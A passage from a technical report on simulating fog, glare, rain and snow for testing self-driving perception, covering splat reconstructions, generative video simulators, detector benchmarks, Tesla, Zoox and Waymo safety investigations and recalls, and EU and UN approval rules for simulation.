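Here c is a splat's colour and α is the share of light from behind it that it blocks. A pale splat with c = 0.8 and α = 0.3 in front of a solid dark car with c = 0.1 gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The fog law gives the same 0.31 for that car in fog that lets 70% of its light through. The fitting can therefore wrongly reconstruct fog as pale, half-transparent objects. According to *NimbusGS* (2026), haze, rain and snow in a recording end up in the splats' shapes and colours and leave blotches floating in the air.

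A misplaced splat can look right from every recorded position but wrong from the next lane. If the cameras never saw the far side of a parked van, the reconstruction has a hole there.

### Changing the light and weather in a reconstruction

A splat's colour depends on both the surface and the light that fell on it during the drive. A grey wall that reflects 40% of full sunlight and a white wall that reflects 80% of half as much light are equally bright, so the splats for both store a brightness of 0.4. To show the street at another hour, the program would need each wall's reflectance, which the stored brightness doesn't give. The shadow of a lamp post is also stored, as a dark strip on the road, so it stays there when the tester moves the sun.

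Inverse rendering tries to separate a scene's shapes and materials from its lighting, so that a program can relight the scene for a different sun position. *Apollo World* (2026) lists this among the ways to change a reconstructed driving scene, and *BRDFusion* (2026) and *SRUG* (2026) combine it with generative models. A tester can then request an exact sun angle, but the picture is only as accurate as the estimate of the materials. If the program records a shadow as dark asphalt, the shadow stays in the picture at every simulated time of day. A tester could check for such errors by driving the same street again in the evening and comparing the real shadows with the predicted ones.

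Fog is easier to control because its effect depends mainly on distance, and LiDAR provides the distances in a reconstruction in metres. *DehazeGS* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a fog law to each splat. It starts from foggy photographs, estimates the scattering coefficient and the atmospheric light along with the splats, and then removes the fog.

Conversely, a tester could add fog to a clear reconstruction, using β = 0.06 per metre for a visibility of 50 metres. Some recent methods render camera and LiDAR data from the same splats, so the tester could apply the same fog to both sensors' data. But as with fog added to photographs, the sharp shadows of a sunny street would remain.

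Simulating rain and snow requires adding objects to the scene. *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) adds splats to a finished reconstruction without refitting it, and *RainyGS* (2025) bases its rain on physical simulation. *Weather-Magician* (2025) shows different intensities of snowfall and densities of snow cover, which CARLA's weather settings don't offer. *GSRAIN* (2026) uses physically calibrated rainfall in reconstructed driving scenes to help match simulated rain to real rain.

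### The same detectors on real and reconstructed images

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested three camera detectors on real nuScenes images and on NeRF versions of the same images. They fitted the NeRFs without the test images, but the test camera positions were on the recorded path. They also measured detection agreement by using the detections on real images as ground truth for those on NeRF images, then doing the reverse and averaging the two scores.

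| Detector | mAP, real images | mAP, NeRF images | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.322 | 0.135 | 46% |
| PETR | 0.386 | 0.202 | 55% |
| BEVFormer | 0.384 | 0.291 | 77% |

PETR and BEVFormer did equally well on real images, but BEVFormer did much better than PETR on the NeRF images. A developer using this simulator to choose between them would have been misled.

These results come from easy conditions. Lindström and colleagues excluded night and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare and water spray at the time. The agreement fell for more distant objects.

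Training the detectors further on real images altered to look like NeRF images raised FCOS3D's mAP on the NeRF images from 0.135 to 0.245 and hardly changed its score on real images. PETR also improved on the NeRF images, but its score on real images fell from 0.386 to 0.314. A company that uses this method has to put the retrained detector in its cars, or it will have tested a different detector from the one it sells.

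Lindström and colleagues also tested these retrained detectors with the simulated car moved sideways. The agreement between BEVFormer's detections on simulated and real images fell from 77% on the recorded path to 68% at 1 metre and 60% at 2 metres. For FCOS3D, it fell from 62% to 43% and 40%. No real images exist from the shifted positions, and a detector might do somewhat worse there even with perfect images, because a car that was visible from the original position may be hidden from the new one.

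The most recent comparison for LiDAR is *Instant LiDAR* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at NVIDIA and tested the company's reconstruction software, NuRec, and their own faster method. Their method uses a trained network to predict the splats instead of fitting each scene separately, followed by some merging and filtering. They ran one unchanged detector on real LiDAR scans from six Waymo recordings and on reconstructed scans. The table gives the detector's average precision.

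| Scans | Objects | Real | NuRec | Instant LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the scene | Vehicles | 0.692 | 0.569 | 0.516 |
| Used to build the scene | Pedestrians | 0.616 | 0.443 | 0.458 |
| Held back | Vehicles | 0.671 | 0.445 | 0.524 |
| Held back | Pedestrians | 0.591 | 0.250 | 0.336 |
| Sensor moved 3 m left | Vehicles | – | 0.247 | 0.434 |
| Sensor moved 3 m left | Pedestrians | – | 0.053 | 0.266 |

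At 3 metres, slightly less than a lane's width, the detector found almost no pedestrians in NuRec's scans. Hidden objects can explain only part of this, because they would affect both methods equally and the detector scored much higher with Instant LiDAR. Only 24 scans were held back, so small differences in those rows mean little.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator for complete driving systems, can use NuRec to draw its camera images. According to *Argus* (2026), AlpaSim's reconstructions are faithful only near the recorded path, so the simulator keeps the car within 4 metres of it. The LiDAR results suggest that detection can become much worse at distances well under 4 metres from the recorded path.

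### Repairing the view from the next lane

Image generators can fill in some of what a reconstruction lacks. Che and colleagues train one to repair images rendered from shifted positions, guided by the nearest real photograph and the LiDAR points. Without this guidance, the repaired images were still blurry or contained invented details. A second network then changes the splats to match the repaired images, so later images need no repair.

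Storing the repair in the scene also suits paired tests. If the generator repaired the clear and foggy pictures separately, it might fill the same hole with a hedge in one and a wall in the other. Repairing the splats first and adding the fog afterwards puts the same hedge in both. The hedge may never have existed, but that matters little when comparing two kinds of weather.

### From a prompt to a video

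A generative simulator can produce video without a 3D model of the street. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model trained on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. Another AI model wrote captions for the training clips, covering scenery, weather and traffic. OmniDreams learned to turn random noise into video that fits a caption and a map of the scene.

To run a test, the developer supplies a first image, a text prompt and a map that shows the lanes, the signs and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian. The single-camera version then generates eight frames at a time, using its earlier frames as memory. When the driving system steers or brakes, the simulator redraws the map from the car's new position and the model generates the next frames to match.

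The boxes and lanes give the tester fairly direct control over the traffic, but the tester can control the weather only by describing it in the prompt. The captions might describe a street as foggy, but they don't include the fog's extinction coefficient, so the model can't learn what a visibility of 50 metres looks like. Prompting it with "heavy fog" produces something similar to the clips whose captions mention heavy fog.

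Those clips are confounded in the same way as other recorded data. If foggy streets in them tend to have wet roads and lit headlights, the model may add both when the tester asks only for fog. The boxes keep the listed cars in place, but a car's colour, a pedestrian's clothes and the state of the road can still change. NVIDIA shows edited scenes in which the road and the distant background look stable, but these are selected examples and don't measure what else changed.

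Because generation starts from random noise, two runs with the same prompt can also show different cars in the same boxes. A tester who wants paired scenes that differ only in weather has to start both runs from the same noise, and even then the new prompt may change other things.

### Checking the generated weather

Researchers usually check whether generated weather belongs to the right category. *M4World* (2026) has a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a scene is sunny. *AutoAWG* (2026) uses an image classifier to sort frames into sunny, rainy, foggy and snowy. A thin mist and a fog with 50 metres of visibility could both be classified as foggy, so neither check would help find the visibility at which a detector fails.

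*AutoAWG* also runs a detector on the altered frames and treats a high mAP as evidence that the traffic is still there. This check makes sense for producing training data but is a poor way to choose a generator for testing, because thick fog should lower mAP. A generator with a high score may produce fog that doesn't obscure any traffic.

Light is easier to specify. In *Drive&Gen*, a project that Waymo supported, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on about ten million short driving clips. They calculated the sun's height and direction from each clip's time, date and location, and gave the model both angles. A tester can therefore request a sun 5 degrees above the horizon, but would have to measure the shadows in the video to be sure they fall at the right angle. The model has only two weather settings, rain and no rain.

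### Detectors and planners on generated video

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) took a detector trained on real data and ran it on videos from six generators. The best generator, DiST-4D, scored 33.2% in detection, against an upper reference of 44.7%. OpenDWM scored 22.0%, the lowest of the six, although people had rated its videos the most realistic. In tracking, which depends on objects staying the same from frame to frame, DiST-4D scored 15.3% against a reference of 36.3%.

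*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that a detector reached 82% of its real-data performance on generated data. It used a different detector and generator from DiST-4D, so the result doesn't show that its generator is better. The generator may have drawn a car that the detector didn't recognise, drawn it in the wrong place, or left it out, and any of these could contribute to the 18% gap. If it left the car out, the test still counts the car as missed by the detector because the label includes it.

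*Drive&Gen* compared how a planner, which predicts the car's path directly from video, responds to real and generated clips. Wang and colleagues paired each real clip with a generated one showing the same traffic, sampled ten paths for each, and tested whether the two sets of paths differed by more than chance. They found no significant difference in 69.6% of scenes. A perfect generator would reach about 95%, because the test wrongly reports a difference in about 5% of cases.

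Leaving out the boxes put the cars in the wrong places, yet the figure fell only from 69.6% to 55.3%. The test evidently misses many real differences, so 69.6% is weaker evidence of realism than it seems.

They also generated the same traffic at different hours and in different weather. The table gives the planner's average error over five seconds.

| Video | Error |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.755 m |
| Generated, same conditions | 0.859 m |
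| Generated, noon | 0.865 m |
| Generated, midnight | 0.876 m |
| Generated, no rain | 0.858 m |
| Generated, rain | 0.874 m |

Switching from real to generated video increased the error by 0.105 metres, about ten times the 0.011 metres added by switching from noon to midnight. If generation adds the same error at both times, the comparison between them is still valid. But if the generated video is slightly less realistic at night than during the day, that alone could account for the difference. The clips are also only 128 by 128 pixels, so a distant pedestrian may be a pixel or two wide, and they would be of little use for testing a detector.

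### Claims and measurements from NVIDIA, Waymo and Wayve

Of the three companies, NVIDIA has published the most detailed measurements. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* ran four driving systems through 501 scenes in AlpaSim, once with NuRec's images and once with images generated by OmniDreams. The systems ranked in the same order by collisions and road departures both times. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy" for the real world.

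That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The test used NuRec's images as the reference instead of real drives, and it counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was not hard to predict. A random order of all four systems would have matched one time in 24.

The researchers also compared the two simulators on drives that strayed from the recorded path, using a statistical measure of how closely videos resemble real ones. NuRec's images quickly became less realistic as the car moved farther from that path, while the realism of the generated images changed much less. On 20-second drives, however, the generated video became steadily less realistic, and its measured difference from real video was almost three times as large in the last five seconds as in the first five. A pedestrian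 who steps out after 18 seconds therefore appears in poorer images than one who steps out after two.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a generator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces both camera and LiDAR data. Engineers can control the car's movements and the layout of the road and traffic, and they can use language to control the scene's appearance. The examples cover six times of day, from dawn to night, and five kinds of weather. Waymo states that the model stays realistic on routes where splat reconstructions break down, and supports this with videos. The announcement gives no figures for how Waymo's perception system responds to real and generated versions of the same scene.

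Wayve, a British company, makes a similar series of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) lists weather, time of day, country, road layout and the car's own motion among its controls. In December 2025, James reported in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve had launched a larger successor, which the company describes as purpose-built for evaluating driving systems.

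### Hand-built and learned simulators compared

| | Hand-built, such as CARLA | Reconstructed | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image realism | Visibly artificial from every position | High near the recorded path, poor a few metres away | High on and off the path, but may include invented details |
| Independence of factors | Most settings can change alone | Vehicles and cameras can move alone, but the recorded light stays unless a relighting method removes it | Boxes hold traffic in place, but a new prompt can change other things |
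| Physical units | Sun angles in degrees, while fog and rain need measuring | Distances in metres, so fog can have a set visibility | Mostly words, sometimes sun angles |
| Exact labels | Yes, from the scene data | As accurate as the boxes on the original recording | Boxes are exact, but the image may not match them |
| Repeatability | Good for images if the tester replays the traffic and lets the lighting settle | Good for a fixed scene and camera position | Requires the same starting noise and software |
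| Cost of a new scene | Artists' work | One drive, plus about 1 to 100 minutes of computing | A first image, a map and a prompt, but more computing for every frame |

The range of reconstruction times comes from Kang and colleagues. NuRec took 80 minutes per scene on the Waymo recordings and 98 on an NVIDIA dataset, while their own method took about one minute and two minutes, respectively. A company that wants to test its detector on 10,000 streets may care more about reconstruction time than about any other row in the table.

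### Combining them

Some developers combine hand-built simulators, which offer precise control, with learned ones, which produce more realistic images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scenario and draws the camera images with splats fitted to the recording. CARLA moves the cars, so the scene responds when the driving system brakes or steers. In a test on one real urban drive, a driving model's behavior matched its on-road behavior more closely in Cam2Sim than in CARLA alone. One drive is not enough to show how widely this improvement applies.

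CARLA now supports this kind of combination itself. CARLA's *AI Rendering* describes two options, reconstruction with NuRec and restyling of CARLA's own images with Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA video model. With NuRec, CARLA supplies the map and the road users, and NuRec renders the frames, so turning up CARLA's fog would presumably not change them.

For the restyled images, NVIDIA promises "endless variations of lighting, weather and terrain" from simple prompts. If the prompt sets the weather, the tester loses CARLA's main advantage. A more careful tester would set the sun and fog in CARLA, restyle the images, and then measure whether restyling changed the contrast of a distant car.

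A tester could simulate fog with both realism and control by starting from a drive recorded under thick cloud, which leaves no sharp shadows. The tester would reconstruct the street, keep the camera close to the recorded path and add fog at visibilities of 200, 100 and 50 metres. The test should count only the cars that the detector finds in both the original photographs and the fog-free reconstruction, just as Ruiz and colleagues counted only objects that the detector initially recognised.

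This method would not work for a low sun or for headlights at night, because the recording contains neither. To vary those one at a time, the tester still needs either a simulator that computes the light from its sources, as CARLA does, or a reconstruction with reliable relighting.

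## Failures on the road and what approval rules ask of simulation

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, investigates when crashes suggest a defect. Since 2024 it has been investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance fails in glare, fog and dust. In Europe, an authority must approve an automated vehicle before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer can use simulated tests as evidence only after showing that the simulator is credible.

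### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

NHTSA's investigation began with four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles with the system at 2,410,002. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency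 was also reviewing six more incidents that might be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Missing a vehicle and failing to warn of impaired cameras are separate faults. A detector may miss a car in fog, but the driver can still brake if the system detects that its cameras are impaired and gives a warning in time. mAP measures only how well the detector finds objects, so a detector's score in fog doesn't show whether that warning would come in time.

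Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA then asked Tesla for something close to a controlled experiment. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect an object and at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must give the values, such as visibility or fog density. If it has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions, and why.

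Detection distance limits the safe speed. Suppose that in some fog a system detects a stopped car at 50 metres. By the stopping formula that the NIST researchers used, with a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt, the car can stop in time at speeds up to 74 km/h (46 mph). If a supervising driver has to notice the danger and take over, which might take 2.5 seconds, the limit drops to about 52 km/h (32 mph). A system that holds motorway speed in that fog is driving too fast, even if its detector performs as well as possible.

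NHTSA also wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and how often the software was right and wrong. It asks whether updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility changed the rate of missed detections, as a stricter confidence cutoff would.

On 6 August 2026, in the last official step on record, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its 24 answers, including those on individual crashes and on Tesla's own tests. The extension did not cover the detection distances, which were still due on 12 August.

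### Robotaxis in smoke and flood water

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox released an update on 15 July.

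Zoox called this the only event of its kind that it had experienced, but fires aren't too unusual to test. In a letter that month to companies with autonomous vehicles, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency" and said such scenes are not rare edge cases, as quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

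Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 also concerned weather. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records the defect as a failure to stop after detection. A test that only counted detected hazards would therefore have passed the car. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio on 4 April.

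A second Waymo recall is harder to classify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report describes the defect without mentioning weather, so it belongs with the scene factors, such as the ambulance in front of the stop sign.

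### What a preset list would have tested

None of these companies is known to test with CARLA's presets, but the presets are a useful comparison because many researchers use them.

| Condition on the road | Closest CARLA preset | What the preset lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | The sunset presets, with the sun at 15° | A sun near the horizon and in line with the road |
| Fog | The night presets | Thick fog in daylight |
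| Airborne dust | DustStorm | Any level between no dust and the maximum |
| Smoke over part of a street | None | Smoke |
| Flooded lane | The hard-rain presets, with puddles at 90 | Water deep enough to stop a car |

Thirteen of the 22 presets contain rain, darkness or both. NHTSA limits its investigation to conditions that a car can't clear, and notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness. Most of the presets therefore cover conditions outside the investigation, and very few cover glare or dust. Rain and darkness still need testing, because NHTSA wouldn't count a crash in ordinary rain among the nine crashes, however badly the detector performed.

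The presets also hold the weather constant, but the first four Teslas crashed after entering an area of poor visibility. The key measure in that situation is how quickly the system detects the change. A tester who sets CARLA's values directly can thicken the fog as the car approaches a stopped vehicle, then record when the detector first finds the vehicle and when the system issues a warning. A glare test needs to vary only two factors, the sun's height and its angle to the road. With four levels of each, 16 runs would cover every combination, and a second set without the vehicle would show how often the system brakes unnecessarily.

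Smoke takes more work to simulate. CARLA's fog fills the whole scene, so someone would have to build the plume as an object, and the test would be only as good as that person's understanding of how smoke appears in camera and LiDAR data.

### What crash reports leave open

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate, because the vehicles don't always drive with FSD on and are seldom in fog. If, for illustration, they had covered a billion miles with FSD on, there would have been one such crash per 111 million miles. If only 1% of those miles were in reduced visibility, the rate in those conditions would be one per 1.1 million miles, a hundred times higher.

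NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which would supply the billion miles in this example but not the 1%. Estimating the 1% would require matching routes and times with weather records and, for glare, knowing which way the car was heading.

The count of nine is also uncertain. NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. A letter from Senator Markey's office says that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the missing cases may include some of the worst. Outsiders see even less because the federal records are redacted. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questioned how much the public can learn from them.

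A crash report cannot establish the cause by itself. If a car driving into the sun hits a stopped van and the supervising driver fails to brake, glare may have hidden the van from the camera, or the detector may have missed it because of its unusual shape. Glare may also explain why the driver didn't brake. A simulator could replay the approach with the sun behind the car. If the detector then found the van in time, glare would be the likely cause, provided the simulated glare affected the camera as real glare does.

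Crash reports are the only evidence here that needs no assumption about which conditions matter. Testers could learn about smoke from the Zoox robotaxi that drove into it, even if they hadn't thought to test for it. Each report gives testers a factor to add to their simulations, but no way to determine how much weight that factor should have.

### How Waymo says it prepares for snow

Waymo's blog post *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes in general terms how the company prepares for new weather. It divides winter weather into what is in the air, from a light dusting to a whiteout, what is on the road, and what has piled up beside it. Waymo reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

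Waymo says it then combines three kinds of test. Road driving provides real conditions, and closed courses let engineers create dangerous ones, such as a loss of grip on ice. Simulation lets testing continue through the summer and covers events too rare to wait for, such as the snowfall in New Orleans, which Waymo calls a once-in-100-years event. Afterwards, Waymo sets rules for when its cars may operate, based on local conditions.

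This is the company's own statement, and it contains no results. Waymo doesn't give the range of snowfall it simulated, how often its detectors missed a pedestrian in snow, or how it checked the simulated snow against real snow. The plan is sensible, since each kind of test covers a weakness of the others, but an outsider can't judge from it whether the cars are ready. Waymo applied the last step after the April flood, when it restricted driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

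### What the approval rules require

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, so it would apply to a robotaxi but not to a driver-supervised system like FSD. To use simulated results, a manufacturer has to pass a credibility assessment of its simulation tools. It has to show what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, and that their code and data are sound. The assessment also covers the training of the people who use the tools and how well the tools suit the vehicle's operational design domain.

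The regulation separates verification from validation. Verification checks that the program calculates what its developers intended, and would catch a bug like the one in CARLA's wetness setting. Validation compares the simulator with physical measurements, testing parts such as the sensor model both individually and together. A manufacturer that relied on CARLA's fog setting for a car with LiDAR should fail validation, because the setting doesn't affect the LiDAR data.

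A sensitivity analysis is the closest the regulation comes to varying single factors. The manufacturer changes the simulator's parameters to find which ones affect the results most, and therefore which parts of the simulator need the most careful checking. A manufacturer could complete this analysis without measuring how recall falls as visibility drops from 200 to 50 metres. The manufacturer must also state the conditions in which its vehicle will operate and those for which its simulator is valid, but the regulation sets no common levels of fog, rain or sun height. Two vehicles could therefore both be approved for fog after tests at quite different visibilities.

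UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It allows simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or public road, but the manufacturer must show that the simulated results correlate with physical tests. WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. Such regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so even if the forum voted on schedule, the rules would not have been binding by early December 2026. The forum's guidelines for testing automated vehicles combine simulation with audits, track tests, road tests and monitoring after approval.

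ISO 34502, a voluntary standard from 2022, deals more directly with perception. It sorts dangerous scenarios by the part of the driving task they disturb. Glare that blinds a camera disturbs perception, a car cutting in disturbs the judgement of traffic, and a slippery road disturbs control. Perception disturbances depend on how each sensor works, so a tester would look for low contrast with a camera and weakened echoes with a LiDAR. Tests cover the reasonably foreseeable range of conditions, and the benchmark for avoiding a crash is a competent and careful human driver.

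Separating disturbances in this way makes single-factor tests easier to plan, and the idea of foreseeable ranges gives testers a reason to use more than a handful of presets. But the standard doesn't require paired scenes or a factorial design. A tester could follow its categories, choose one fog scenario and one glare scenario, and never test them together.

### How much road testing simulation can replace

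The main argument for replacing road tests with simulation is that some test conditions are rare and some tests are dangerous. Suppose a tester wants to know how a car responds to a pedestrian at five visibilities, four sun heights and three walking speeds. Repeating each combination ten times takes 600 approaches. On a real road, the tester would have to wait for each visibility to coincide with each sun height and then put a person, or at least a dummy, in front of the car. A simulator could run all 600 approaches in a day or less, and repeat them after every software update.

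The opposing argument is that running more simulations can't reveal failures whose causes the simulator leaves out. If it has no smoke, a million runs will not include a case like Zoox's. The simulator may also be least accurate in the conditions testers most want to use it for. Glare, for example, depends on the lens, dirt on the windscreen and automatic exposure, which are hard to model. No experiment described here has compared a detector's performance in simulated and real glare at the same sun angle.

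Neither the EU regulation nor UN Regulation 157 accepts simulation without physical evidence. *Entwicklung autonomer Autos*, published in the trade magazine Autohaus in June 2026, says that virtual kilometres and AI-generated scenarios are fundamentally changing development, but that others will decide whether simulation may replace real test drives.

The answer could reasonably differ by condition. For fog, testers can measure how a detector performs at a few visibilities in a weather hall, and a simulator that matches those results could fill in the visibilities between them and add scenes that don't fit indoors. For low sun, they can measure performance on a closed road at a known hour, with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. Until someone has done that for a given camera, simulated glare is better suited to finding sun angles worth testing on a track than to replacing the track test.
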